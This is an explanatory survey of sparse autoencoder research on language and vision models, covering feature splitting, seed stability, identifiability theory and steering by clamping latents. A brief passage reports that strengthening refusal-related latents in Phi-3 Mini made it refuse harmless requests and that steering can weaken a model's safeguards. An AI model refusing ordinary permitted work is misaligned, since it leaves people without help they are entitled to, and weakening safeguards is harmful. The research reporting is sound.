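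Some concepts cannot be captured by a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Seven evenly spaced days are about 51.4 degrees apart. A direction pointing at Monday reads 1 on Monday and cos 51.4° ≈ 0.62 on both Tuesday and Sunday, so it cannot distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. Two perpendicular directions are enough to identify every day.

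An autoencoder can represent the circle of weekdays with seven latents, one for each day. Each latent points at its own day and has a threshold just above 0.62, so it stays inactive on the other days. Each would have an accurate label and a high interpretability score, yet no single latent would show that Tuesday follows Monday. Engels and colleagues recovered the circle by grouping latents that write to similar directions and plotting what each group reconstructs together. They also changed an activation's position on the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. This changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, so the models use the circle to answer such questions.

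### Matching groups of latents to bird markings

If concepts are often spread over several latents, a test should allow for that from the start. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. The test used photographs of birds that people had annotated with details such as the colour and pattern of each body part, and everyday scenes annotated with the objects in them.

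Their procedure first picks the latent whose firing best matches an annotation. It then sets aside the images that this latent covers, picks the latent that best matches the rest, and stops after three latents or when another would not improve the match. The group counts as active if any of its latents fires. This works when the dictionary has split a concept into kinds that different latents cover. It cannot capture a concept found only where two latents overlap, such as a striped belly when one latent fires on stripes and another on bellies.

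A match could still come from something that merely accompanies the concept, such as the background of the photograph. The team therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, for example the same bird with a plain breast and with a spotted one. The latents for "spotted" should switch on and those for "plain" should switch off:

score = average change in the latents for the added attribute − average change in the latents for the removed one

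If the "spotted" group switches on in 60 percent of pairs and off in 10 percent, its average change is 0.5. If the "plain" group switches off in 40 percent and on in 10 percent, its average change is −0.3. The score is then 0.8. Untrained autoencoders and random activations scored close to zero, so this test lacks the weakness that random baselines exposed in several language benchmarks.

Groups of up to three latents matched the annotations better than single latents in every design, but supervised probes did better still. Larger dictionaries often matched the annotations more closely but responded less reliably to the edited images. With TopK autoencoders on birds, the match improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, typically several hundred to about a thousand latents, although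 Matryoshka autoencoders did best on everyday scenes with 2,048. These sizes don't transfer to language models, which have to represent far more than bird markings. But the results suggest that some matches in large dictionaries are coincidences, and that editing the input can reveal them.

### What spreading can explain

Defenders of autoencoders can reply that a concept spread over several latents is still represented. This is a good answer to the tests that allowed only one latent, such as those that used the best single latent for harmful intent or answerability, and those that found no single latent matching certain board positions. It could also explain the living-room latent, since the dictionary may well have another latent for the French phrase that a search using English examples would not be expected to find.

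This answer is weaker where researchers allowed many latents. Chaudhary and Geiger's masks could select any number of them, Kantamneni and colleagues used up to 128, and Smith and colleagues tried up to 50. In the test of harmful intent, even the full reconstruction did worse on new jailbreaks. A classifier that weighted every latent separately might recover some of that loss, but it would need enough labelled examples to set thousands of weights, and the ordinary probe was already almost perfect.

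When a concept is spread across many latents, their labels are also less useful for editing. In GPT-2 small, the mask for "country" selected most of the latents active on a city's name. If changing the country really requires changing that many latents, the label on any one of them is a poor guide to the effect of the whole edit.

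## Would another training run find the same latents?

Most of the tests so far examined a single trained autoencoder. But its latents also depend on factors unrelated to the language model, such as the random initialization and the dictionary size. If a second run on the same activations produced different latents with equally good labels, each label could still accurately describe when its latent fires. But each latent would be only one of many convenient ways to describe the activations, and there would be little reason to call it a unit of the model.

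*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, it is complete, and its units cannot be divided further. Retraining with a new random seed tests uniqueness, while comparing dictionaries of different sizes tests the other two properties.

### Matching latents across seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. Every run saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed. The order of latents within a run is arbitrary, so they matched latents between two runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once with encoder vectors and once with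 decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, since the closest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically reach only about 0.15. But it is a loose standard for calling two latents the same, because it allows an angle of up to 46 degrees between them. Even by this standard, only 42 percent of the latents were shared. Most pairs were either close or almost unrelated.

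When Paulo and Belrose compared nine training runs, about 35 percent of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. On Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model they tried, two dictionaries of 131,000 latents shared only 30 percent of their latents. The overlap also shrank when they trained larger dictionaries on one model or let more latents be active at once, and it grew with longer training.

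Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable. Latents that recurred in more runs had higher detection and fuzzing scores on average, but many found only once also scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it, and the partner's vague description, about characters inside longer words, scored 0.56. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for its contrast, so it is not typical, but it shows that a single run can miss a latent that a person could easily name.

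By contrast, Leask and colleagues had reported that 94 percent of latents in GPT-2 small had a match above 0.7 in another dictionary of the same size. Their autoencoders used ReLU with an L1 penalty, and Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with that design. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared designs on one layer of GPT-2, using dictionaries of 16,384 latents. They call a latent stable if at least 95 percent of the other runs contain a match for its decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5 percent do.

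| Design | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |

The most repeatable design therefore also reconstructs activations worst. Anthropic used ReLU with an L1 penalty for Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI used TopK for GPT-4, so Anthropic's latents may be more repeatable. But neither company reported a second run of its largest dictionary, and both dictionaries are more than a hundred times wider than any in these experiments.

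Gemma Scope cannot settle the question either. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all of its autoencoders started from the same random seed, so some of the similarity between them may come from that shared seed.

### Which latents come back

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders for their main experiment. The average latent had a match in about 75 percent of the other runs, but few latents were close to that average. Many recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. This smaller group still made up about 8 percent of latents after 10 billion tokens of training. Paulo and Belrose found a much larger share, 35 percent, without a counterpart on Pythia, perhaps because they also required the encoder vectors to match and used twice as many latents.

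The stable latents fired on 0.44 percent of tokens on average and the unstable ones on 0.18 percent. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of descriptions of unstable latents and 11 percent of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 percent of the unstable descriptions and 32 percent of the stable ones. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88 percent accuracy. Deleting unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than deleting stable ones, even when the team deleted four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower firing rate.

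Stability can also distinguish trained models from random ones when interpretability scores don't. When the team trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, descriptions of the latents could still score highly, as Heap and colleagues had found for Pythia, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. Stable latents therefore seem to depend on something GPT-2 learned. They can still be faulty, because absorption and hedging both lower the training loss and so can produce the same faulty latent in every run.

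Individual unstable latents rarely recurred, but together their directions spanned roughly the same region of activation space from run to run. Suppose three related features lie in one plane. Any two non-parallel directions in the plane can describe every point in it, so different runs may settle on different pairs. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example of this with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a plane. The ordinary features recurred almost every time, but those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

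In GPT-2 itself, the shared region is much less compact, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768. The team does not claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

### From one San Francisco latent to eleven

Dictionary size changes the latents more visibly than the seed does. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two in its place, and the largest has eleven narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues had already seen this effect, called feature splitting, in their one-layer model, where a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

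Splitting could be harmless if small and large dictionaries are like coarse and detailed maps of San Francisco, because a researcher could choose the scale that suits the task. In that case, larger dictionaries would only subdivide what smaller ones already contain and would add no new information. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents between dictionaries, a method they call stitching.

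"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. It then added the contribution of a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller dictionary's reconstruction and measured the error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and the reconstruction now contains it twice. Latents with no counterpart in the smaller dictionary above a cosine similarity of 0.7 mostly lowered the error, and the rest mostly raised it.

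Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no such counterpart in the smallest. One fires on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10 percent. The team then swapped in the remaining latents in groups, with each group replacing the latents it resembled in the smaller dictionary. These swaps usually left fewer latents active per token. A larger dictionary therefore adds information and also rearranges old information into a sparser form.

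The rearrangement can also combine concepts instead of dividing them. Suppose a model is shown three shapes, each in three colours. Six latents are enough, three for colour and three for shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents can give each combination its own, so that only one is active for each coloured shape. Training for sparsity favours the nine combined latents, although "blue square" is no more basic a concept than "blue".

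To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the first one's 49,152 decoder directions. It represents each direction as a sum of about four "meta-latents" from a set of 2,304. The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini saw only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and had to choose that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. However, the other four descriptions belonged to random latents, so a broad resemblance would often have been enough to identify the right one.

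The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. Leask and colleagues conclude that many latents in large dictionaries are compounds of simpler ones and that no dictionary size gives canonical units. The evidence for compounds is good but partial, because the meta-latents explained only 55 percent of the variance in the latents' directions. The rest of the Einstein direction may be specific to Einstein. Absorption would also produce such compounds, like the "short" latent whose direction also included "starts with S".

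### The case for atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the view that a true set of features exists and that larger dictionaries approach it. They start from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is exactly a sum of at most K of M features. The features' directions are assumed to be distinct enough for the sum to determine which features are in it.

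They prove that if features also occur in every combination and vary freely in strength, this set is the only efficient one. No other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer active latents, and one with fewer latents in total must sometimes use at least twice as many at once. The condition about strengths rules out the "blue square" latent, because a single direction can replace "blue" and "square" only if the two always appear in the same proportion. If an image can be strongly blue and only roughly square, the combined latent makes errors.

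Real dictionaries probably have far fewer latents than there are features, so the more useful result is what Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle. If a dictionary has m latents and the right number of them can be active, it recovers every feature that is common enough compared with the combined frequency of all the features ranked below m. As m grows, that combined frequency falls, so larger dictionaries recover the same features plus rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the guaranteed number of features grows with the square root of m, so a dictionary 32 times larger guarantees less than six times as many. In simulations, autoencoders recovered many more features than the guarantee.

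The principle gives three predictions. Peng and colleagues tested them on dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b.

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Many latents in a small dictionary persist in all larger ones | Match the directions of 4,096 latents against five larger dictionaries | 73% (Gemini) and 69% (Nemotron) had a match in all five |
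| Dictionaries trained on different text share latents | Match dictionaries of 16,384 latents across five collections of text | 26 to 59% matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components, a standard statistical decomposition |
| Large enough dictionaries have latents for general and specific concepts together | Find the best latent for word prefixes, places and species at every level of generality | Average accuracy at every level was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents |

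The last prediction is the most surprising, because it implies that a general latent lost to splitting should return in a larger dictionary. This happened in the Gemini dictionaries for words beginning with "a". In the dictionary with 512 latents, one latent fired on at least 88 percent of the words with each of the prefixes "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the general latent still fired on all the "ah" words but on only 24 to 39 percent of the other groups, which now had their own latents. With 131,072, a general latent fired on at least 93 percent of each group, alongside the specific latents.

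Peng and colleagues attribute the loss to latents that combine several true features, which they call molecules. Suppose the true features are "pet", "dog" and "cat". If a dictionary has only one latent available for them, it learns a blend that fires on every pet. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no single latent fires on pets in general. With three, it can learn each feature separately. The San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet would also be molecules, since they share a component for the city, and the theory implies that Anthropic allowed too few latents to be active at once.

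However, the smallest dictionaries in this test had 32 active latents, while the two largest had 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed more active latents in the smaller dictionaries, the general "a" latent no longer disappeared. They acknowledge that splitting may therefore come mainly from limiting active latents too tightly. This supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's warning about low L0 more than it supports the idea that dictionary size alone brings general latents back.

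The results are also limited because they come from embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for searching or comparing texts. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 worked on the activations of single tokens instead. The same principle may apply there, but Peng and colleagues leave that test for future work.

### When the data allow only one answer

A dictionary is identifiable if the activations are compatible with only one set of directions, apart from their order. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) ask when a simple autoencoder would find that set. They assume that features are independent and equally common, that activations are linear sums of them, and that overlapping features point partly in opposite directions. The autoencoder must also have at least as many latents as there are features.

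Full recovery is then guaranteed only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where an activation almost never contains more than one feature. If the number of latents also equals the number of features, the solution is unique. Without extreme sparsity, even an autoencoder with the lowest possible loss can get the features' strengths wrong. Suppose three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the model gives the second and third opposite directions. The activation is then (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2). The latents' values are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature looks weak although it is the strongest, and the third looks absent.

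Extreme sparsity is not a realistic description of a language model, whose autoencoders usually need dozens of active latents per token. Other results allow several features at once but impose further conditions:

- Each activation contains only a limited number of features, and there are at least as many examples as features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* requires both, but does not require the number of features to be known in advance.
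- Features that occur together have sufficiently distinct directions.
- Features occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together.
- The autoencoder reconstructs the activations accurately.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, show why the directions matter. Suppose two runs learn exactly the same three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). One run can describe the activation (1, 1) with the first two latents and the other with the third alone. Both are accurate, but anyone reading the labels would get two different accounts of the same token. Nelson and colleagues prove that this can happen in general, so matching directions across seeds, as the experiments above mostly did, is not enough to show that two runs agree. They rule it out by requiring

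(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where D is the dictionary, δ is small, and z is any combination of the latents active on two typical activations. In the example, z = (1, 1, −1.41) gives Dz ≈ 0, which violates the left-hand inequality.

Hierarchies of concepts break the condition about varied combinations, because a concept like "dog" never occurs without its parent, "pet". Peng and colleagues can still guarantee that the latents fire at the right times, but not that their directions are unique. The direction for "dog" can contain any negative amount of "pet" if the "pet" latent fires more strongly to compensate. Two training runs could therefore produce "dog" latents that fire on the same texts but have different effects when edited.

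These theorems concern how well a dictionary can do in principle, but training may not find the best one. The same limitation applies to *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, where Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) study which concepts ReLU latents could pick out at all. A single latent divides activation space with one flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates all of the concept's examples from everything else. A group of latents that must all fire together can isolate more concepts, but it still fails if an unrelated activation lies between two examples of the concept. Retraining would not produce an exact match for such a concept with latents used in this way.

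### Common latents and rare ones

Some of these results are more compatible than their titles suggest. About 70 percent of Peng and colleagues' latents persisted, while Paulo and Belrose matched only 30 to 42 percent. But the 70 percent is for a dictionary of 4,096 latents, which should contain mostly common features. The roughly 3,000 latents that persisted would make up only about 2 percent of a dictionary of 131,072. Common latents can recur almost everywhere while most latents in a large dictionary are rarer and do not recur. In all three studies, latents that fire more often were generally more likely to recur, though Paulo and Belrose found exceptions among frequent latents.

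Falling overlap is also compatible with progress, because the number of repeatable latents could rise while their share falls. Paulo and Belrose write that autoencoders seem to diverge with scale, because the percentage of shared latents falls. But 42 percent of 32,768 latents is about 14,000, and 30 percent of 131,072 is about 39,000. These figures come from different models, so they illustrate the possibility but do not establish a trend.

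The disagreement about compounds is harder to resolve. Leask and colleagues take latents such as Einstein's as evidence that dictionaries have no natural end point. Peng and colleagues regard them as a stage that a larger and less tightly restricted dictionary would move past. The GPT-2 dictionary with the Einstein latent had about 42 active latents per token, which may be too few under Peng and colleagues' theory. Yet allowing more active latents, which should separate compounds into their parts, made TopK dictionaries less repeatable in both seed studies. Researchers could test the two accounts against each other by training several seeds with 128 or more active latents on a language model's residual stream, then decomposing the latents that recur.

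The rarest latents matter most for the production models because larger dictionaries were supposed to add them. The unstable latents in GPT-2 fired an average of about 1.8 million times per billion tokens. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for concepts mentioned only about 83 times per billion tokens, and nobody has shown whether a second training run would find latents for the same concepts.

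## Does a latent that detects a concept also control it?

A latent's label usually describes the text on which the latent fires. To steer a model with the latent, that is, to change the model's output by altering its activations, researchers have to assume that the label also describes what happens when the latent's value is raised. That is a separate claim, because a latent's firing depends on the layers before it, while its effect depends on the layers after it. When researchers raised single latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, the output changed in striking ways that matched the labels. In broader tests on open models, latents steered much less well on average than a simple prompt did, although choosing latents more carefully can recover part of the difference.

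### Clamping

To steer Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues held a latent at a fixed value while the model ran, which they call clamping. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use the same procedure and set it out step by step. At each token:

1. The encoder turns the activation x into latent values.
2. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂, and the researchers record the error x − x̂, the part that the autoencoder failed to rebuild.
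3. They replace the value of one latent with a chosen number α and decode again.
4. They add the recorded error to the new reconstruction and pass the sum to the next layer.

The reconstruction cancels out, which leaves the kind of edit that Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend. If the latent originally had the value z and writes to the direction d, the next layer receives

x′ = x + (α − z) d

Clamping therefore moves the activation along one direction. Researchers often state α as a multiple of the latent's maximum, the highest value it reached on a large sample of text.

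The five-latent autoencoder from the opening example shows what a large α does. The activation was (1.2, 1.6, 1.0), and latent 3, labelled "question", had a value of 0.90. Clamping latent 3 to 9 changes the activation to (1.2, 1.6, 9.1), which is about four times as long and points almost entirely in latent 3's direction. If we run the encoder on this new activation, latent 4, which was inactive before, has a value of 6.46. Nobody edited latent 4, but it becomes active because its direction overlaps with latent 3's.

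### Demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues clamped several of the latents whose firing they had studied:

| Latent | Clamped to | Effect on Sonnet's output |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 times its maximum | Sonnet identified itself as the bridge |
| Transport infrastructure | 5 times its maximum | Sonnet mentioned a bridge when it otherwise would not have |
| Code error | 3 times its maximum | Sonnet invented an error message for correct code |
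| Code error | −5 times its maximum | Sonnet ignored a bug and gave the output of the corrected code |
| Addition | 5 times its maximum | Sonnet gave 3 as the result of code that multiplies 1 by 2 |

The code-error latent is the most convincing of these, because raising and lowering it had opposite effects. When it was set to 3 times its maximum, Sonnet reported that Python could not add two integers. When it was set to −5 times its maximum and the prompt ended with a marker for a new line of code, Sonnet rewrote the faulty function without the bug. The team warned that this last result depended on the details of the prompt. With the addition latent clamped, Sonnet also explained its wrong answer by saying that the function returns the sum of its inputs, which suggests the edit changed how Sonnet understood the code rather than just making the digit 3 more likely.

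These tests could have contradicted the labels, because the team wrote the labels from contexts in which the latents fire, then clamped the latents in contexts where they were inactive. Runs without clamping also provide evidence for the addition latent. When Sonnet had to evaluate code containing an addition function, this latent was among the ten with the largest estimated contribution to the answer.

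A few successes cannot show how often a label predicts a latent's effect. The researchers chose the latents, prompts and strengths, and readers do not know how many other combinations did nothing or produced nonsense. The strengths are also outside the range of normal use. A ReLU latent cannot be negative, so the encoder never produces −5 times the maximum. An edit of that size can show that a direction is able to cause a behaviour, but the direction may contribute little to it at ordinary values.

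### Steering social bias in Sonnet

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the effects of steering with benchmark scores instead of chosen examples. The team steered with each of 29 latents related to social bias and political ideology from the largest Sonnet dictionary. They added a constant amount of the latent's direction to the activations, set by a steering factor between −20 and 20. They ran every test on every latent so they could see its effects on subjects outside its label.

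Sonnet's accuracy on MMLU and PubMedQA, which test general and medical knowledge, held up reasonably well for all 29 latents at factors between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range. At extreme factors the model sometimes became unusable. The team therefore looked for useful effects only between −5 and 5.

For bias, the team used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that measures reliance on stereotypes in nine categories, together with questions about abortion and immigration. These are some of the changes as the factor rose from −5 to 5:

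| Latent's label | What the team measured | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias | +10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias | +13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| A latent specific to immigration | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9% |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47% |
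| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-immigration answers | From 25% to nearly 0 |

Several latents clearly had the effect their labels suggest. But the gender latent changed age bias more than gender bias, and the anti-abortion latent changed answers about immigration more than five times as much as the immigration latent did. The anti-abortion latent did not appear to fire on text about immigration, so a description of when it fires would not have revealed this effect.

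The label also didn't show whether the latent would increase or reduce bias. Strengthening "gender bias awareness" increased the bias score, though the name might suggest the opposite. Anthropic notes that such a label describes the topic of the text on which the latent fires, not whether the latent promotes or opposes anything. The team suggests that strengthening the latent may have made Sonnet overemphasise gender in its answers.

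Raising either of two latents, "Multiple perspectives and balance" or "Neutrality and impartiality", tended to reduce bias in all nine BBQ categories. At a factor of 5, the multiple perspectives latent lowered the age bias score by 17 percent and the disability score by 7 percent, but the overall score by only about 3 percent. Accuracy on the BBQ questions stayed the same with this latent and dropped slightly with the neutrality latent.

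Some of the unexpected effects may come from the model rather than the autoencoder. People's views on abortion and immigration tend to go together, so a model trained on their writing may link the two subjects. In a preliminary comparison, Anthropic tried to change the same political answers with prompts instead of steering and found comparable on-target and off-target effects. If that result holds, even a perfect latent for opposition to abortion could shift answers about immigration.

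The study covered only 29 of millions of latents and estimated each answer's probability from ten samples, which made small effects hard to detect. The team also steered the model both while it processed the question and while it answered, so some of the changes may come from the model misreading the question. The study is still the best evidence about steering with latents in a production model, and the team concluded from it that the contexts in which a latent fires do not reliably predict its effects.

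### AxBench

Anthropic did not compare steering with latents to other steering methods, apart from that small trial with prompts. Wu and co-authors did so in 2025 with AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering hundreds of concepts in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took the concepts from existing descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept came with a latent that was supposed to represent it. This should have given autoencoders an advantage.

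For the detection test, a language model wrote passages with and without each concept. Some passages without the concept used related words in a different sense, so spotting a keyword was not enough. The detection score is the AUROC for separating the two sets of passages.

For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers pushed it towards a concept that had nothing to do with the instruction. A judge model then gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

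score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A response with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5. If any of the three is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method can't do well by repeating the concept endlessly or by giving a good answer that leaves the concept out.

The table gives averages over two layers of each model:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not applicable | 0.615 |
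| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| The latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| The latent that best detects the concept in labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference-in-means method takes the average activation on text with the concept, subtracts the average on text without it, and uses the result as a direction. It detected concepts best but steered poorly. The linear probe detected concepts almost as well and steered worst of all. Latents chosen by their labels did badly at both. Their average steering score was 0.165, the same as if 11 percent of the responses had scored 1.5 and the rest 0.

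The last row of the table gives the most direct evidence. Using labelled examples to choose a better detector raised the latents' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve their steering at all. Many of the original labels were evidently poor guides to when the latents fire.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and co-authors introduced with the benchmark, uses a single direction to both detect a concept and steer towards it reasonably well. Editing along a single line therefore does not fully explain why latents steer poorly. However, ReFT-r1 was trained on examples of the desired output, while an autoencoder learns only to reconstruct activations.

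Probes steer badly partly because a good classifier's weights do not have to point along the signal it detects, an older result from brain imaging that Jørgensen and Hansen cite. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (s + n, n), where s is the strength of the concept and n is something unrelated. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers s exactly by subtracting n. But adding (1, −1) to the activation raises s by 2 and lowers n by 1. To change s alone, a researcher would have to add a multiple of (1, 0). An autoencoder partly avoids this problem because each latent has separate vectors for detecting and writing, and clamping uses the writing vector, so something else must explain why latents that detect well do not steer well.

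### Input latents and output latents

A latent may detect a concept because later layers use that information, without making the model write about the concept. For example, a latent that fires on an opening quotation mark might help the model close the quotation, in which case raising its activation would not produce more opening marks.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish between input latents, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model has read, and output latents, which affect its writing in ways a person can understand. They scored latents on both properties and found that few scored high on both. The concepts in AxBench came from labels that describe when a latent fires, so the benchmark probably tested many input latents on steering, a task suited to output latents.

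Conversely, one latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words associated with reputation, but Paulo and colleagues found no simple description of the text that activates it. Its detection score was 0.6, not far above guessing. The latent fires where a word about reputation is likely to come next, and many different sentences can lead up to such a word. Its effect on the output is easy to describe, but describing the inputs that activate it would require reproducing much of what the model computes before the latent fires.

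Ordinary interpretability scores would class this latent as a failure, so Paulo and colleagues developed an intervention score to measure whether a latent's effect can be put into words. They start with passages that activate the latent and cut each one off at the first token where it fires. The model then continues the passage twice, for up to eight tokens, once normally and once with an added amount of the latent's direction. A judge model estimates how likely the description is, given each continuation:

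S = average of [log p(z | steered text) − log p(z | ordinary text)]

Here z is the description, such as "Asia", and p is the judge's probability that z describes what is amplified in the text. If the judge gives "Asia" a probability of 0.01 after reading the ordinary text and 0.02 after reading the steered text, that pair of texts contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A score near zero means the continuations provide no evidence for the description.

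A very strong edit would make almost any latent look interpretable, because the model would write the same few words every time. The team therefore compared latents at about the same edit strength. They measured strength as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the edit, and adjusted each edit until the divergence was close to a set value.

Trained latents scored higher than latents from a random autoencoder, and the right descriptions scored higher than shuffled ones. Scores were also higher in later layers. At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, the intervention score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score, so latents whose firing was easier to describe tended to have effects that were, if anything, slightly harder to describe.

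The fuzzing score evaluates a description of when a latent fires, while the intervention score evaluates a description based only on the words that the edit made more likely. The result supports the division into input and output latents and suggests that many latents need a second label. Because the two scores use different descriptions, the result does not measure how often a description of when a latent fires correctly predicts its effect.

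### What strong edits do to the rest of the model

Even an output latent can steer badly if the edit produces activations that don't occur in normal use. Anthropic compares such states to ungrammatical sentences. Later layers were trained on ordinary combinations of directions, not on one direction at ten times its usual size. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

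*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) measured this kind of damage in Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. Strengthening latents connected with refusal made the model refuse harmless requests more often and lowered its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The model refused none of the test questions, so the lower scores must reflect a loss of ability or a change in how it used what it knew. A smaller edit does less damage but also has less of the intended effect. Templeton and colleagues report that steering can also weaken a model's safeguards, so an edit that looks harmless on one test still needs checking on others.

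Some side effects come from interference with other latents, as in the five-latent example. This interference may be too small to affect the model when a latent has normal values, but clamping the latent at ten times its maximum makes the interference ten times as large as it is at that maximum. Faults in the dictionary cause more side effects. If hedging has mixed part of another concept into a latent's direction, clamping the latent also raises or lowers that concept, even though the latent may still fire on the right text.

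Anthropic suggests several gentler edits: rescaling a latent only where it is already active, removing a direction instead of pushing it below zero, and changing a latent only when another latent is active. The bias study did not test any of them.

### Does a latent have the same effect every time?

Steering with a fixed direction also assumes that the direction does roughly the same thing in different contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in Gemma 2 2B with three autoencoders of about 65,000 latents each. They studied latents at their natural values, which avoids the problem of extreme edits.

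The team ran the model on an autoencoder's reconstruction with and without one latent, and recorded how removing it changed the model's scores for every token in its vocabulary. They repeated this in up to 64 contexts and scaled each set of changes to a vector vᵢ of length 1. The average similarity between the n vectors shows how consistent the latent's effect is:

C = [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ vᵢ · vⱼ, summed over all pairs with i ≠ j

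If the latent always promotes the same tokens in the same proportions, C is 1. If it promotes "apple" in one context and "car" in the next, the vectors are nearly perpendicular and C is close to 0. The team also looked for more complex patterns, such as effects that vary within a few shared directions.

They studied two groups of latents. One came from tasks in which the model has to use its prompt, such as copying a word that followed an earlier sequence, applying a made-up rule or translating a word. These latents were active in at least 90 percent of the examples for a task. The other came from the RAVEL test of editing facts, where a trained mask had selected latents for a city's country. The table combines the three autoencoders and leaves out latents with fewer than eight usable contexts:

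| Effect across contexts | Prompt tasks | Country facts |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 | 25 |
| A few shared directions or similar low-dimensional structure | 3 | 2,032 |
| Opposite directions, or several separate ones | 0 | 26 |
| Spread over many directions | 74 | 2,589 |
| No pattern that met the team's criteria | 159 | 5,960 |
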